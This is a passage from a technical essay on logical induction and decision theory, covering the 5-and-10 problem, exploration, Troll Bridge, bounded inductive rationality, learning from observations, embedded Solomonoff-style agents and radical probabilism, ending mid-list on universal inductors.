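*Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post, adds that the problem starts before the condition is disproved. Logical inductors learn to recognize families of false sentences long before the disproofs arrive. Traders then need very little money to distort probabilities conditional on these sentences, as with any unlikely condition. Accurate traders still win in the end if the condition is undecidable, but if it is disproved, the disproof eliminates the worlds in which they had made their gains.

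### Judging consequences by the length of proofs

The post's alternative is to measure how quickly a false assumption leads to a contradiction. Suppose the shortest derivation of a contradiction from an assumption A has a million characters, and adding φ to A cuts this to 10,000. Then φ fits badly with A, and in a first version of the proposal its value given A is at most 0.01. If φ does not shorten the derivation, its value can be as high as 1. This gives the right kind of answer about Fermat, since "1 = 2" leads to a contradiction almost immediately, while E leaves most of the derivation still to be done.

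The resulting values aren't probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen. The proposal's main rules allow a value of one half for every set of one, two or three of these events. There are four statements of the form "one of these three events happens", so a $1 bet on each would cost $2 in total at these values. Under any probability distribution the four bets would cost $3, because each event appears in three of the statements. Three of the bets are sure to pay out, so a trader could buy all four for a sure profit of $1. The post gives up probability distributions for this reason. It also leaves open whether values with all the properties it requires always exist.

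Short proofs can also be misleading. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses whether to take option 1. If it doesn't, it gets 5. If it does, it gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. PA is consistent, so intuitively option 1 would pay 10. But suppose the agent takes option 1 only if it finds a proof in PA, below some fixed length, that doing so pays 10. PA can then prove quite easily that option 1 would pay 0:

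- If the agent takes option 1, it has found such a proof. PA also proves that the agent takes option 1, since a finite computation shows it.
- PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and so that PA is consistent.
- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

The agent never takes option 1, and the short proof gives the wrong account of what would have happened if it had.

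### The 5-and-10 example

Any deterministic program that compares its options faces counterpossibles, because it will produce only one output and the statement that it produces a different one is logically false. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that conditional prices can be a very poor guide for such a program.

In round n, an agent chooses between 5 and 10. Write A_n for its choice. Its payoff is U_n = A_n/10, so taking 5 pays 0.5 and taking 10 pays 1. The agent consults a logical inductor and follows this rule:

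- If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take 5.
- Otherwise, take 10.

Here E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is the market's expectation of the payoff on day n, calculated from prices conditional on the agent taking 5. We would like the agent to learn to take 10, but Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which it takes 5 forever. The market resembles LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the money. Each round goes as follows:

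1. The rich trader uses conditional contracts to hold the expected payoff of 5 at about 0.5 and the expected payoff of 10 at about 0. No other trader has enough money to move these figures much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
3. The payoff is 0.5, so the trader's bets about taking 5 were accurate and it breaks even on them.
4. Its bets about taking 10 are void, because the agent didn't take 10.
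5. The trader still has all its money, and does the same in the next round.

| The agent takes | Contracts on U_n given 5, at 0.5 | Contracts on U_n given 10, at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accurate, no gain or loss | Void |
| 10 | Void | The rich trader loses $1 on each |

The trader would lose money only in the case in the second row, which never happens. The example assumes that the deductive process settles A_n and U_n before the next round. If it is slower, the trader can use the same strategy on a sparser sequence of rounds.

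Provability induction does not prevent this. It makes the price of "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" approach a dollar, because the sentence is an easy theorem, but the sentence is true whenever the agent takes 5. If the market assigns a probability of 0.1% to "A_n = 10" and 0.001% to "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1", the theorem can have a probability of at least 99.9% while the probability of a payoff of 1, given that the agent takes 10, is only 1%.

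The argument's premise is that the market is tested only on conditions that come true. In the 5-and-10 example, the market's own prices determine which condition comes true, so a mistaken price for the outcome of taking 10 stops the agent from taking 10, which is the only event that could correct the price.

### Is the rich trader realistic?

A commenter on the post, William_S, asked whether the main problem is that one trader holds most of the wealth, or whether the method also fails in other ways. If the main problem is the rich trader, William_S suggested, one could add new traders before each decision, with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some ε. That might force the misleading trader to lose its wealth.

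Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work, because the contracts are void unless the agent takes 10. If the market assigns a 10% chance to that and the agent takes 5, the rich trader gets its money back as before.

Eisenstat also defended the use of such an extreme trader, arguing that the dynamics of a logical inductor are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider something like the worst case. Eisenstat called it a difficult question whether the problems found this way correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but expected that they do, partly because of a similar concern about Solomonoff's predictor. Some of that predictor's hypotheses might predict well for a long time and then mislead whoever relies on them.

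This defends the example well as a test of the criterion, since a criterion that permits such a market can't guarantee sensible choices. The example is weaker evidence about LIA. If an accurate trader were richer than the misleading one, it could push the expected payoff of 10 above 0.5. The agent would then take 10, and the misleading trader would lose its stake. The outcome therefore depends on which traders start with the most money, which in LIA is determined by an arbitrary list. Nobody has shown that a natural ordering of that list would avoid the problem.

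### Occasional random exploration

The agent could sometimes take an action just to see what happens. In Garrabrant's version, it takes 5 if the market gives "A_n = 5" a probability below ε, takes 10 if "A_n = 10" has a probability below ε, and otherwise compares the expectations as before. If ε is 1%, the price of "A_n = 10" can't stay clearly below a cent, because the agent would then take 10 and anyone who bought at that price would profit. The price stays close to a cent, and efficient traders can't predict the rounds in which the agent explores.

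The rich trader now loses a dollar per contract in about one round in a hundred, and it eventually runs out of money. The agent converges to taking 10, in the sense that the fraction of rounds so far in which it took 5 keeps returning to about ε or lower.

Experimenting at random is a problem when some actions are too dangerous to try even once. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 1% in each round has only about a 0.004% chance of avoiding it for a thousand rounds. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski notes that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when the information is worth the risk, but expects that proving it learns enough would require assuming there are no such traps.

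Garrabrant considers another cost more serious. Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action at random, which may differ from what would happen if it took that action by choice. To illustrate this, he changes the payoff to

U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n(A_n = 5))/1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking 10, but it gets far more if the market expects it to take 5. With ε = 1%, the payoffs are:

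| Usual choice | P_n(A_n = 5) | Payoff from 5 | Payoff from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it finds in its experiments that taking 10 yields 0.005 more in that round than taking 5. It therefore ends up taking 10 almost always and earns about 0.011 a round, whereas an agent that usually took 5 would earn about 0.104. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so taking 5 as an experiment never brings the reward for being expected to take 5. The conditional expectations are accurate for the rounds in which the agent explores, but they don't estimate what would happen if it usually took 5.

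### Certainty about what is already proved

Eisenstat pointed out that the original 5-and-10 example can be solved without exploration. The solution requires a logical inductor that gives probability 1 to everything already proved and whose prices are always propositionally consistent, meaning they respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly.

Suppose the deductive process has proved "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" by day n. The price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" is then exactly 0. If "A_n = 10" has any price above 0, the expected payoff of taking 10 is exactly 1, no matter how much money any trader has. The agent compares 0.5 with 1 and takes 10.

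This fully repairs the example, but Eisenstat noted that it works only if the agent can prove what each action leads to. The agent uses a logical inductor to handle cases where it can't find such proofs and has to generalize from experience. If the payoff of 10 depended on a computation that wouldn't finish until day 2^n, the rich trader could again set the expected payoff to 0. Eisenstat thought these cases would need new ideas.

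Conditional beliefs that respect proofs also have their own problem, which Demski discusses under the name Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and gets 0 by staying put. If the agent crosses only because its reasoning is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. If there were a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent would cross only if its reasoning were inconsistent, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and never crosses, although crossing for a good reason would have been safe.

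Demski wanted a conditional bet that still returns the stake when the condition fails but doesn't have to follow a proof of this sort. He had not constructed one. The alternative is to bet on separate sentences about what each action would lead to. But these bets remain in force when the agent does something else, and since nobody observes the result of an action not taken, a mistaken price for it may never change.

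### Training on counterfactuals

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes giving the traders a possible action as an input. Each trader returns one set of trades for the case where the agent takes 5 and another for the case where it takes 10. The market calculates separate prices for each case, and the agent uses them to compare its options. After the agent acts, only the trades for the action it took affect the traders' budgets.

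The prices for the actions the agent actually takes then form a logical inductor that no efficient trader with access to those actions can exploit. The method also avoids dividing by the price of an unlikely action, so traders can no longer use a small amount of money to distort beliefs about taking 10 when the agent is unlikely to take it.

But prices for the other actions carry no guarantee. A trader can bet accurately when its input is 5 and bet on a payoff of 0 when its input is 10. If the agent always takes 5, this trader has a perfect record. The scheme removes the division from the 5-and-10 example but keeps the premise that caused the problem. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline.

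### Testing hypotheses by acting on them

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, change what a hypothesis has to do. In each round, a hypothesis recommends one option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. It has no way to bet against an option that it doesn't recommend. The agent chooses an option and makes its own estimate of the reward. It has to meet two conditions:

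- No overestimation: in the limit, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by taking the options it recommends. The sum of reward minus promise over these tests must fall without limit as the agent continues to reject the hypothesis.

In the original 5-and-10 example, one hypothesis is "take 10 and expect 1". An agent that always took 5 and estimated 0.5 would have to test this hypothesis. Every test would pay exactly 1, so the sum would stay at 0 and the agent would have no grounds to reject it. The agent must therefore estimate at least 1 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking 10 in nearly every round.

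Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the average amount paid out per round goes to 0. In one of their examples, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) in round n.

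Suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends 5 and promises 0.5, and a later hypothesis recommends 10 and promises 1. The later one wins its first auction once it has saved more than 0.5. It then receives a reward of 1, which lets it bid 1 from then on, so a single test permanently changes the agent's behavior. How soon that test happens depends heavily on the allowance.

| Number of the better hypothesis | Rounds to the first test, allowance 1/(n·i²) | Rounds to the first test, allowance 1/(√n·i²) |
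|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 9 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10^21 | about 660 |
| 100 | about 10^2171 | about 6.3 million |

The larger allowance also meets the two requirements, but it sets a weaker limit on how far the agent may overestimate its rewards. After a million rounds, the average overestimate can be up to about 0.003, compared with about 0.00002 for the smaller allowance. As with LIA, the order of the list matters a lot.

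The general guarantees also concern long-run averages. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that always pays at least some computable amount, it eventually earns at least that amount on average. If an option's payoffs are unpredictable but have a known mean, it eventually earns at least that mean on average. For instance, if it repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a new, distant binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6, provided the digits are unpredictable. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, whereas LIA needs far more than its traders.

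Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could also build their kind of agent using a logical inductor with random exploration. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to require randomness, since an agent might not have a source of randomness independent of its environment.

The theory's own agent still has to experiment, because it must test every hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, even if the recommended action is disastrous. These tests can become rarer over time, unlike exploration at a fixed rate, but a single test may be enough to cause the disaster. The theory also evaluates each round only by that round's reward, so it doesn't account for any harm an action does to later rounds.

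The larger sacrifice is that the theory omits beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. It leaves their rewards undefined and doesn't require the agent's estimates to fit together as probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could also imply the coherence that logical inductors have in the limit. Even that might not help with asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because the agent can take 10 to see what happens but can't make the theorem false.

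## Adding observations of the world

The market described so far learns only from theorems, not from observations such as what happens when an agent takes 10. Most practical questions require both logic and observation. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold is unsure how strong the steel is and what the equations imply. *Logical Induction* concentrates on logic but includes two ways to bring in observations.

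One way to give a logical inductor observations of the world is to introduce new atomic sentences b_1, b_2, … that the axioms don't mention. We can read b_n as "the camera's nth bit is 1". The deductive process never outputs anything about these sentences. A reasoner who has seen the bits 1, 0, 1 uses the market's prices conditional on "b_1 and not b_2 and b_3".

The other way to add observations is to have the deductive process announce the bits. On day n it outputs either b_n or "not b_n", along with that day's theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method needs only basic statements that can be true or false and a process that asserts things about them. Some of the statements could be bits from a webcam and others sentences of arithmetic, and one market would then learn about both. They leave this to future work.

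### A camera and a slow program

Suppose a camera records each day whether a lamp is on. On day n, a fast device runs a program g on input n, and the lamp is on if g(n) = 1. Running g on input n takes 2^n steps, and the proof of its output reaches the deductive process on day 2^n. Nobody has told the reasoner that g controls the lamp.

If the deductive process announces the bits, the market discovers the connection. The sentence "b_n if and only if g(n) = 1" is easy to write down, and it follows from PA together with the recorded bits. By provability induction, its price on day n approaches a dollar, although nobody can check it until day 2^n. If half of g's outputs are 1 and no efficient rule can predict them, tomorrow's bit trades at about 50 cents. Once the market has learned the connection, the prices for day 30 develop roughly like this:

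| Day | Price of "bit 30 is 1" | Price of "g(30) = 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | about 50 cents | about 50 cents |
| 30, when the camera records a 1 | about $1 | about $1 |
| 1,073,741,824, when the proof arrives | about $1 | about $1 |

For practical purposes, the observation answers a mathematical question about a billion days before the proof does. Mathematics can also help predict observations. If g took only n² steps, traders could run it in advance, and the price of tomorrow's bit would approach the right answer.

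The middle row assumes that traders can read the camera. Under the official definition, an efficient trader receives only the day number and the prices. On day 30, it would need 2^30 steps to compute the bit, so it couldn't determine whether to buy or sell.

### Matching Solomonoff's predictor in the limit

The main theorem about observations applies to the first method. It compares the limiting beliefs P_∞ with the universal semimeasure M, Solomonoff's ideal predictor. M gives each string of bits the probability that a universal computer's output begins with that string when coin tosses supply its program. A short program is more likely to come up than a long one, so M favors strings that a short program can produce.

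Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

P_∞(σ) > C·M(σ).

Here P_∞(σ) is the limiting belief that the camera's first bits are σ. No such inequality holds in the other direction, because for any constant, some string gets more than that many times as much probability from P_∞ as from M. The proof relies on P_∞ giving PA's axioms a positive joint probability, which M doesn't do.

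The inequality limits the number of bad forecasts. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its successive bits. Suppose the lamp is always on, and P_∞ gives every run of ones a probability of at least 2^(−20). Each time P_∞ gives the next 1 a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times.

A program can print g's outputs, so the same reasoning applies to the lamp that g controls, and P_∞ makes only finitely many bad forecasts about it. But P_∞(b_{n+1} | the first n bits) is the forecast the market would reach after unlimited computation, and the camera delivers the next bit tomorrow, so the reasoner has to use P_n. On day n, no efficient trader has had time to run g on n + 1. As a result, today's forecast for tomorrow can stay near 50% every day.

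### What needs restating

A deductive process must be computable, but the world may not be. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their definitions don't allow someone to choose each new axiom by tossing a coin, because a program must be able to list the axioms. They say one could build an inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they don't build one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses such bits and proposes giving the traders and the deductive process oracle access to them, so that their programs can look the bits up. Garrabrant considers this change unproblematic but doesn't write out the proofs. His claim is plausible, because on day n LIA uses only what the deductive process has output so far and could read the bits as they arrive. Oracle access also gives traders the view of the camera that the lamp example needed.

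Random data causes more trouble for conditioning. After 100 fair coin tosses, the sentence that records them all should cost about 8 × 10^(−31) dollars, and every conditional probability is a ratio of prices no larger than that. The theorem on closure under conditioning doesn't help, because it covers only conditions that an efficient program can list, and its proof requires their joint price to stay above some fixed positive number. For coin tosses, the joint price almost surely goes to 0. If the deductive process announces the bits instead, no division is necessary.

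Several theorems, including those on calibration and pseudorandom sequences, assume that the base theory Γ proves or refutes each sentence. When the deductive process outputs observations, we can replace Γ in these theorems with Γ plus everything the camera will ever record. The theorems may be more useful here than in mathematics, because the answer to each forecast arrives the next day. With feedback this prompt, the market's average error converges to zero.

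Adding observations doesn't help with quantities nobody observes. Suppose the camera shows whether the lamp is on, and h_n is the sentence "the lamp is hot on day n". If nobody measures the temperature and no axiom connects it with the light, the process never outputs h_n or its negation. One logical inductor could end up giving h_n a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and no trader would ever profit from the difference. Much of science is about things that instruments detect only indirectly, so the probabilities a market assigns to claims about them would depend heavily on which traders started with the most money.

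The theory also ties the rate of observation to computing time, since each day brings one new bit and gives traders a limited amount of time to compute. Suppose we deliver the camera's kth bit on day 2^k instead of day k. A trader then has time polynomial in 2^k before the bit arrives, which is enough to run g on k. The price of the bit on the day before it arrives now approaches the right answer instead of 50 cents, even though the lamp and the program are the same as before. In practice, the reasoner can't choose when observations arrive. A camera records at a fixed pace, while LIA takes longer and longer to compute each day's prices, so a forecast for tomorrow might not be ready until long after tomorrow.

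The camera's data may also depend on the reasoner. If the camera sits on a robot, the robot's movements determine which bits arrive, and the market gets no feedback on actions the robot doesn't take. A bit may even depend on the market's own price for it. LIA can handle this the same way it handles sentences about its own prices, but it would be wrong to treat such data as independent evidence about the world.

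### Evidence that someone has selected

People often choose which facts to report. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and passes each of ten tests with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad. A salesperson tells us about three tests it passed.

| How the salesperson chose the three tests | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|
| At random, before seeing the results | 85% |
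| From among the tests it passed | 51% |

The three facts are the same in both cases. A bad product passes at least three of the ten tests about 95% of the time, so a salesperson who looks for passes can nearly always find three. The standard advice is to update on the fact that the salesperson reported these facts, which requires beliefs about how they choose what to report.

Abram Demski has argued that this is much harder than it seems for a reasoner with limited computing power. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and shows by a proof sketch that the listener's beliefs can't meet all four of these conditions:

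- Rich hypotheses: for any list of statements that a program can produce, the listener gives some probability to the speaker going through that list.
- Trust: given that the speaker says X, the listener is certain of X. The speaker may leave things out but never lies.
- Minimal consistency: the probabilities of X and "not X" add up to at most 1.
- Computability: a program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

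Suppose the speaker recites theorems of PA, one after another. By the first condition, the listener gives some probability to the speaker eventually listing every theorem, and after enough theorems this probability can rise to 60%. The listener then gives a probability of at least 60% to hearing any given theorem at some point. Because the listener trusts the speaker, it must also give the theorem itself at least 60%. By minimal consistency, it gives at most 40% to any sentence that PA refutes. If these probabilities were computable, a program could separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences by checking which side of 50% each one falls on, and no program can do this.

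The speaker in this argument can be slow and easy to predict. The difficulty comes from connecting beliefs about what the speaker will say with beliefs about whether it is true.

A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its beliefs on any particular day don't satisfy all the conditions. It can be 60% sure that the speaker will eventually state a theorem while giving the theorem itself a probability of only 20%. Its limiting beliefs can satisfy the first three conditions, but they aren't computable. This seems reasonable, since nobody expects a limited reasoner to draw every consequence at once.

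How we enter the evidence still matters. If the deductive process announces "the product passed test 4", the market has no record that a salesperson chose to report this fact. If it announces "the salesperson said that the product passed test 4", the market can learn how the salesperson behaves. But then the process may never settle whether the product passed, and the result becomes another unobserved fact, like the temperature of the lamp.

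### No guarantees about reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn from rewards which actions are good. Vanessa Kosoy objects that logical induction has no interesting guarantees in this setting. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy thinks logical induction doesn't solve the problems that infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve.

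The objection is correct about the 2016 theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues write that LIA "is not a decision-making algorithm". Good forecasts alone don't produce good choices. The agent that always took 5 had accurate expectations about everything it did and still earned half of what it could have.

One argument for logical induction is that it treats whatever it can't predict as random, whereas a theory built around the worst case, such as infra-Bayesianism, might treat a particle it doesn't understand as an opponent. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over its hypotheses, so it doesn't begin in total ignorance. Also, a good pseudorandom sequence looks random to every fast algorithm, including a limited infra-Bayesian one, so logical induction has no special advantage there. These replies defend infra-Bayesianism well, but nothing in the exchange supplies the missing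 guarantee.

A better answer is that markets can make decisions if we change what the traders do. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a long line of such systems, including one in which auctions choose the actions and any equilibrium of the market gives an optimal policy. It also compares logical induction with the auction-based agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, and treats the main results on both as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can consistently beat a good market. But the auction-based agent meets a different criterion from a logical inductor and lacks a logical inductor's coherent beliefs. This answer therefore shows that the general approach can be useful for choosing actions, but it leaves Kosoy right about logical induction itself.

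### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

Recent work in the Solomonoff tradition has made more progress on observations. It addresses, for example, worlds in which only some of the data follow a rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that M can fail to do so if someone chooses the odd bits based on M's forecasts.

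*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a modified predictor always learns such rules. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. For example, a program might ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite. The oracle answers "yes" at random with probability one half, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half and there is no contradiction.

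With the oracle, the predictor's hypotheses can include programs that use the predictor's own forecasts. The proof uses one that copies those forecasts on odd bits and follows the rule on even bits. The predictor assigns any string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this hypothesis assigns it. Because the two agree on odd bits, the predictor's probability can fall below the hypothesis's only through its forecasts of even bits, and by at most a fixed factor in total.

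Kusum extends this to rules that give only a range for the probability of the next bit. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast for bit t and the permitted range. Then

2·E[d_1² + d_2² + …] ≤ (K + C)·ln 2,

where E is the average over any process that obeys the rule, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule, and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most about 3,466. As with Solomonoff's own predictor, this also limits the expected share of bad forecasts by a given date. The rest of the data can be as complicated as we like.

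This is a stronger result about observation than any in *Logical Induction*, but it assumes away the limits on thinking. The oracle answers questions about the program g at once, however long g runs, so the predictor has no reason to keep pricing the claim about the lamp at 50 cents. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses about their answers that eventually become correct. As with a logical inductor's prices, we don't get a computable bound on how long that takes.

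Agents that act have a further problem, because their own choices are part of the data. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, combines Solomonoff's predictor with unlimited planning, but it treats itself as outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) test a simple fix, predicting actions and observations together as one sequence. They consider a world that repeats the agent's last action back as its observation. For some action sequences, the probability that this agent assigns to the correct observations so far goes to 0.

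Their result is less damaging than it sounds because someone has to choose the actions to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. They also show that the problem disappears in deterministic worlds if the forecasts for the next symbol always add up to 1, which M's forecasts don't. They think a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle resolves these difficulties, though it still has unlimited computing power.

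Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further in this direction. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. With a suitable oracle, each agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe, even if that universe contains other agents of the same kind. Its predictions therefore converge to the truth along the actual course of events. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this work with addressing two known defects of AIXI, which couldn't represent itself or other agents like it.

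These agents can still be wrong about actions they don't take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are beliefs under which following that policy looks best. An agent might believe that any change in its behavior would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never changes its behavior, so it never finds out that it was wrong. The agent that takes 5 forever also never discovers its mistake, so a reflective oracle doesn't remove the need to explore.

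The agents must also all use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this assumption critical and hard to justify, though it suggests that members of a common culture might come close to satisfying it. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version of their agents to lose the guarantee that the true universe is among the hypotheses, and they leave as an open question how much worse the agents' predictions would be.

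## Whether there is a prior behind the beliefs

Solomonoff's predictor and the agents built on it start from a prior, a single probability distribution over everything they might observe. An ideal Bayesian's belief in a sentence φ is P(φ | E), where P is the prior, which never changes, and E is all the evidence so far. To find out what the Bayesian believed before learning some fact, we can remove that fact from E and recalculate the probability.

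A logical inductor's beliefs need not come from updating a fixed prior on evidence. If the base theory has no axioms and its deductive process never outputs anything, a Bayesian never changes its probabilities, because it receives no evidence. But prices that never change fail the logical induction criterion, so a logical inductor must keep changing its prices even though it learns no facts. The prices change because new traders join the market and existing ones can finish longer calculations each day.

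### Conditioning compared with learning by proof

When proofs arrive, they also change prices by moving money between traders. This effect is easiest to calculate for Kelly bettors, who stake the fraction of their wealth that would make it grow fastest in the long run if their beliefs were right. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that if every trader bets this way, the market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When the answer arrives, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave that answer, divided by its market price.

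Suppose traders A and B start with $100 each and consider φ and ψ unrelated. They bet on ψ first and on φ once they know whether ψ is true.

| | Belief in ψ | Belief in φ | Wealth before the proof of ψ | Wealth after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | $100 | $150 |
| B | 30% | 20% | $100 | $50 |

Before the proof, ψ costs 60 cents, and the traders' beliefs about φ average 50%. After the proof, A has three quarters of the money, so φ costs 65 cents, even though neither trader has changed their mind about φ.

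Whether the conditional probability P_n(φ | ψ) matches the later price of φ depends on who trades "φ and ψ". If A and B do, its price is the average of 72 and 6 cents, which is 39 cents. Dividing by the 60-cent price of ψ gives 65%, exactly the later price. But *Logical Induction* allows traders to ignore most sentences, and *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* describes scientific hypotheses in the same way: the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Suppose A and B ignore conjunctions, and a third trader prices "φ and ψ" at 50% of 60 cents, or 30 cents. Then P_n(φ | ψ) is 50%, but φ costs 65 cents after ψ is proved.

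The later price can also be too low. If the deductive process has already output "if ψ, then φ", the conditional probability of φ given ψ may be 100%. Once the process outputs ψ too, φ is true in every plausible world, but the criterion doesn't require φ's price to reach a dollar that day.

Gaps like these can't recur forever in a pattern that an efficient trader can detect. If the market kept making the first mistake with new pairs φ_n and ψ_n, a trader could buy φ_n for 50 cents under a contract that is void if ψ_n is false. Each time a proof of ψ_n arrived, the trader could sell φ_n for 65 cents and keep 15 cents whatever happened next. So conditional probabilities are a good guide to later prices in the long run, but an individual one may be far off.

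### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that a person can rationally change their beliefs without conditioning on something certain. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth in poor light may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything. In *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) quotes Jeffrey's slogan that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

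Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience raises the probability of ψ to q, then

new P(φ) = q·P(φ | ψ) + (1 − q)·P(φ | not ψ).

Suppose a mathematician's beliefs match the prices in A and B's market when it also trades conjunctions. The probability of φ is 65% if ψ is true and 27.5% if it is false. A colleague then sketches a proof that makes the mathematician 90% sure of ψ. The new probability of φ is 0.9·65% + 0.1·27.5%, or about 61%. The rule assumes that the sketch doesn't change the two conditional probabilities.

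Markets can also represent uncertain evidence. We can think of a proof of ψ as a buyer with unlimited money who pushes the price up to a dollar, and of uncertain evidence as a buyer with limited money. For example, a Kelly bettor who is certain of ψ and has three times as much money as A and B together would push the price from 60 cents to 90. On this view, evidence differs from a trader's opinion only in how much money is behind it.

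In 2020, Abram Demski defended Jeffrey's view using logical induction as an example. A defender of conditioning can reply that something is always certain, such as the fact that a camera sent a particular message, and that any change in probabilities can be written as a Bayesian update on suitably chosen extra evidence, as long as no probability rises from zero. Demski accepts the mathematics but asks why we should require updates to take this form. This is a good answer, because even a foolish change of mind can be written as an update, so writing a change that way doesn't make it rational. The answer is especially strong for logical uncertainty, where beliefs change because the reasoner has thought for longer and there may be no new message to condition on.

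Radical probabilism therefore needs other standards for a good change of belief. Demski points to convergence and calibration, which a reasoner has if the right class of bettors can't exploit it, but which Bayes' rule with arbitrary extra evidence doesn't guarantee. He also thinks a reasoner should trust its future beliefs if they come from a process it considers sound, although he concedes that this is an interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms. Logical inductors learn to trust their own later prices as the mathematics defines them, but not necessarily the prices a computer displays tomorrow, which a cosmic ray might corrupt. Demski sees no reason for one logical inductor to trust another about undecidable sentences, even if the other has run for much longer.

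In related work from statistics, *The Diachronic Bayesian* (2025) studies how a Bayesian's probability distribution changes over time and uses betting to test whether the distribution is adequate as it changes.

### Why someone would want the prior back

*Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that does what it would have committed to before making any observations, which requires a prior to return to. Garrabrant gives an example in which an agent sees a random bit b and takes 5 or 10, worth 0.005 or 0.010. If b is 1, it gets another 0.1 if a powerful predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had b been 0. An agent that updates on b always takes 10 and earns 0.010, because when b is 0 the extra 0.1 is no longer available, and when b is 1 the agent can't change what it would have done had b been 0. An agent that takes 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1 earns 0.005 or 0.110, an average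 of 0.0575. Poker players face the same problem, since a player who bets only on good hands reveals what they hold. An agent that can foresee losing reward by updating would want to commit in advance to a different way of making decisions.

When b is a coin toss, a Bayesian can go back to the prior and choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for each value of b. This is harder when b is a digit of π, because the agent needs a state of belief from before it knew the digit, and Garrabrant concludes that a logical inductor's beliefs don't provide one.

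One option is to use the prices from an early day as the prior. The day-100 price for a digit that takes a million steps to compute may well be about 50 cents. But the theory guarantees nothing about day 100, and that day's prices may also reflect too little information to predict a policy's consequences. Prices from a later day would reflect more information, but they may already reflect the digit too. There may be no day on which the prices reflect enough other information but not yet the digit.

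### Universal inductors

Garrabrant's universal inductors were an attempt to provide a better starting point. A universal inductor is a sequence P_1, P_2, … of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. It has two properties:

- A program can compute the probability on day n that the string begins with any given finite string.
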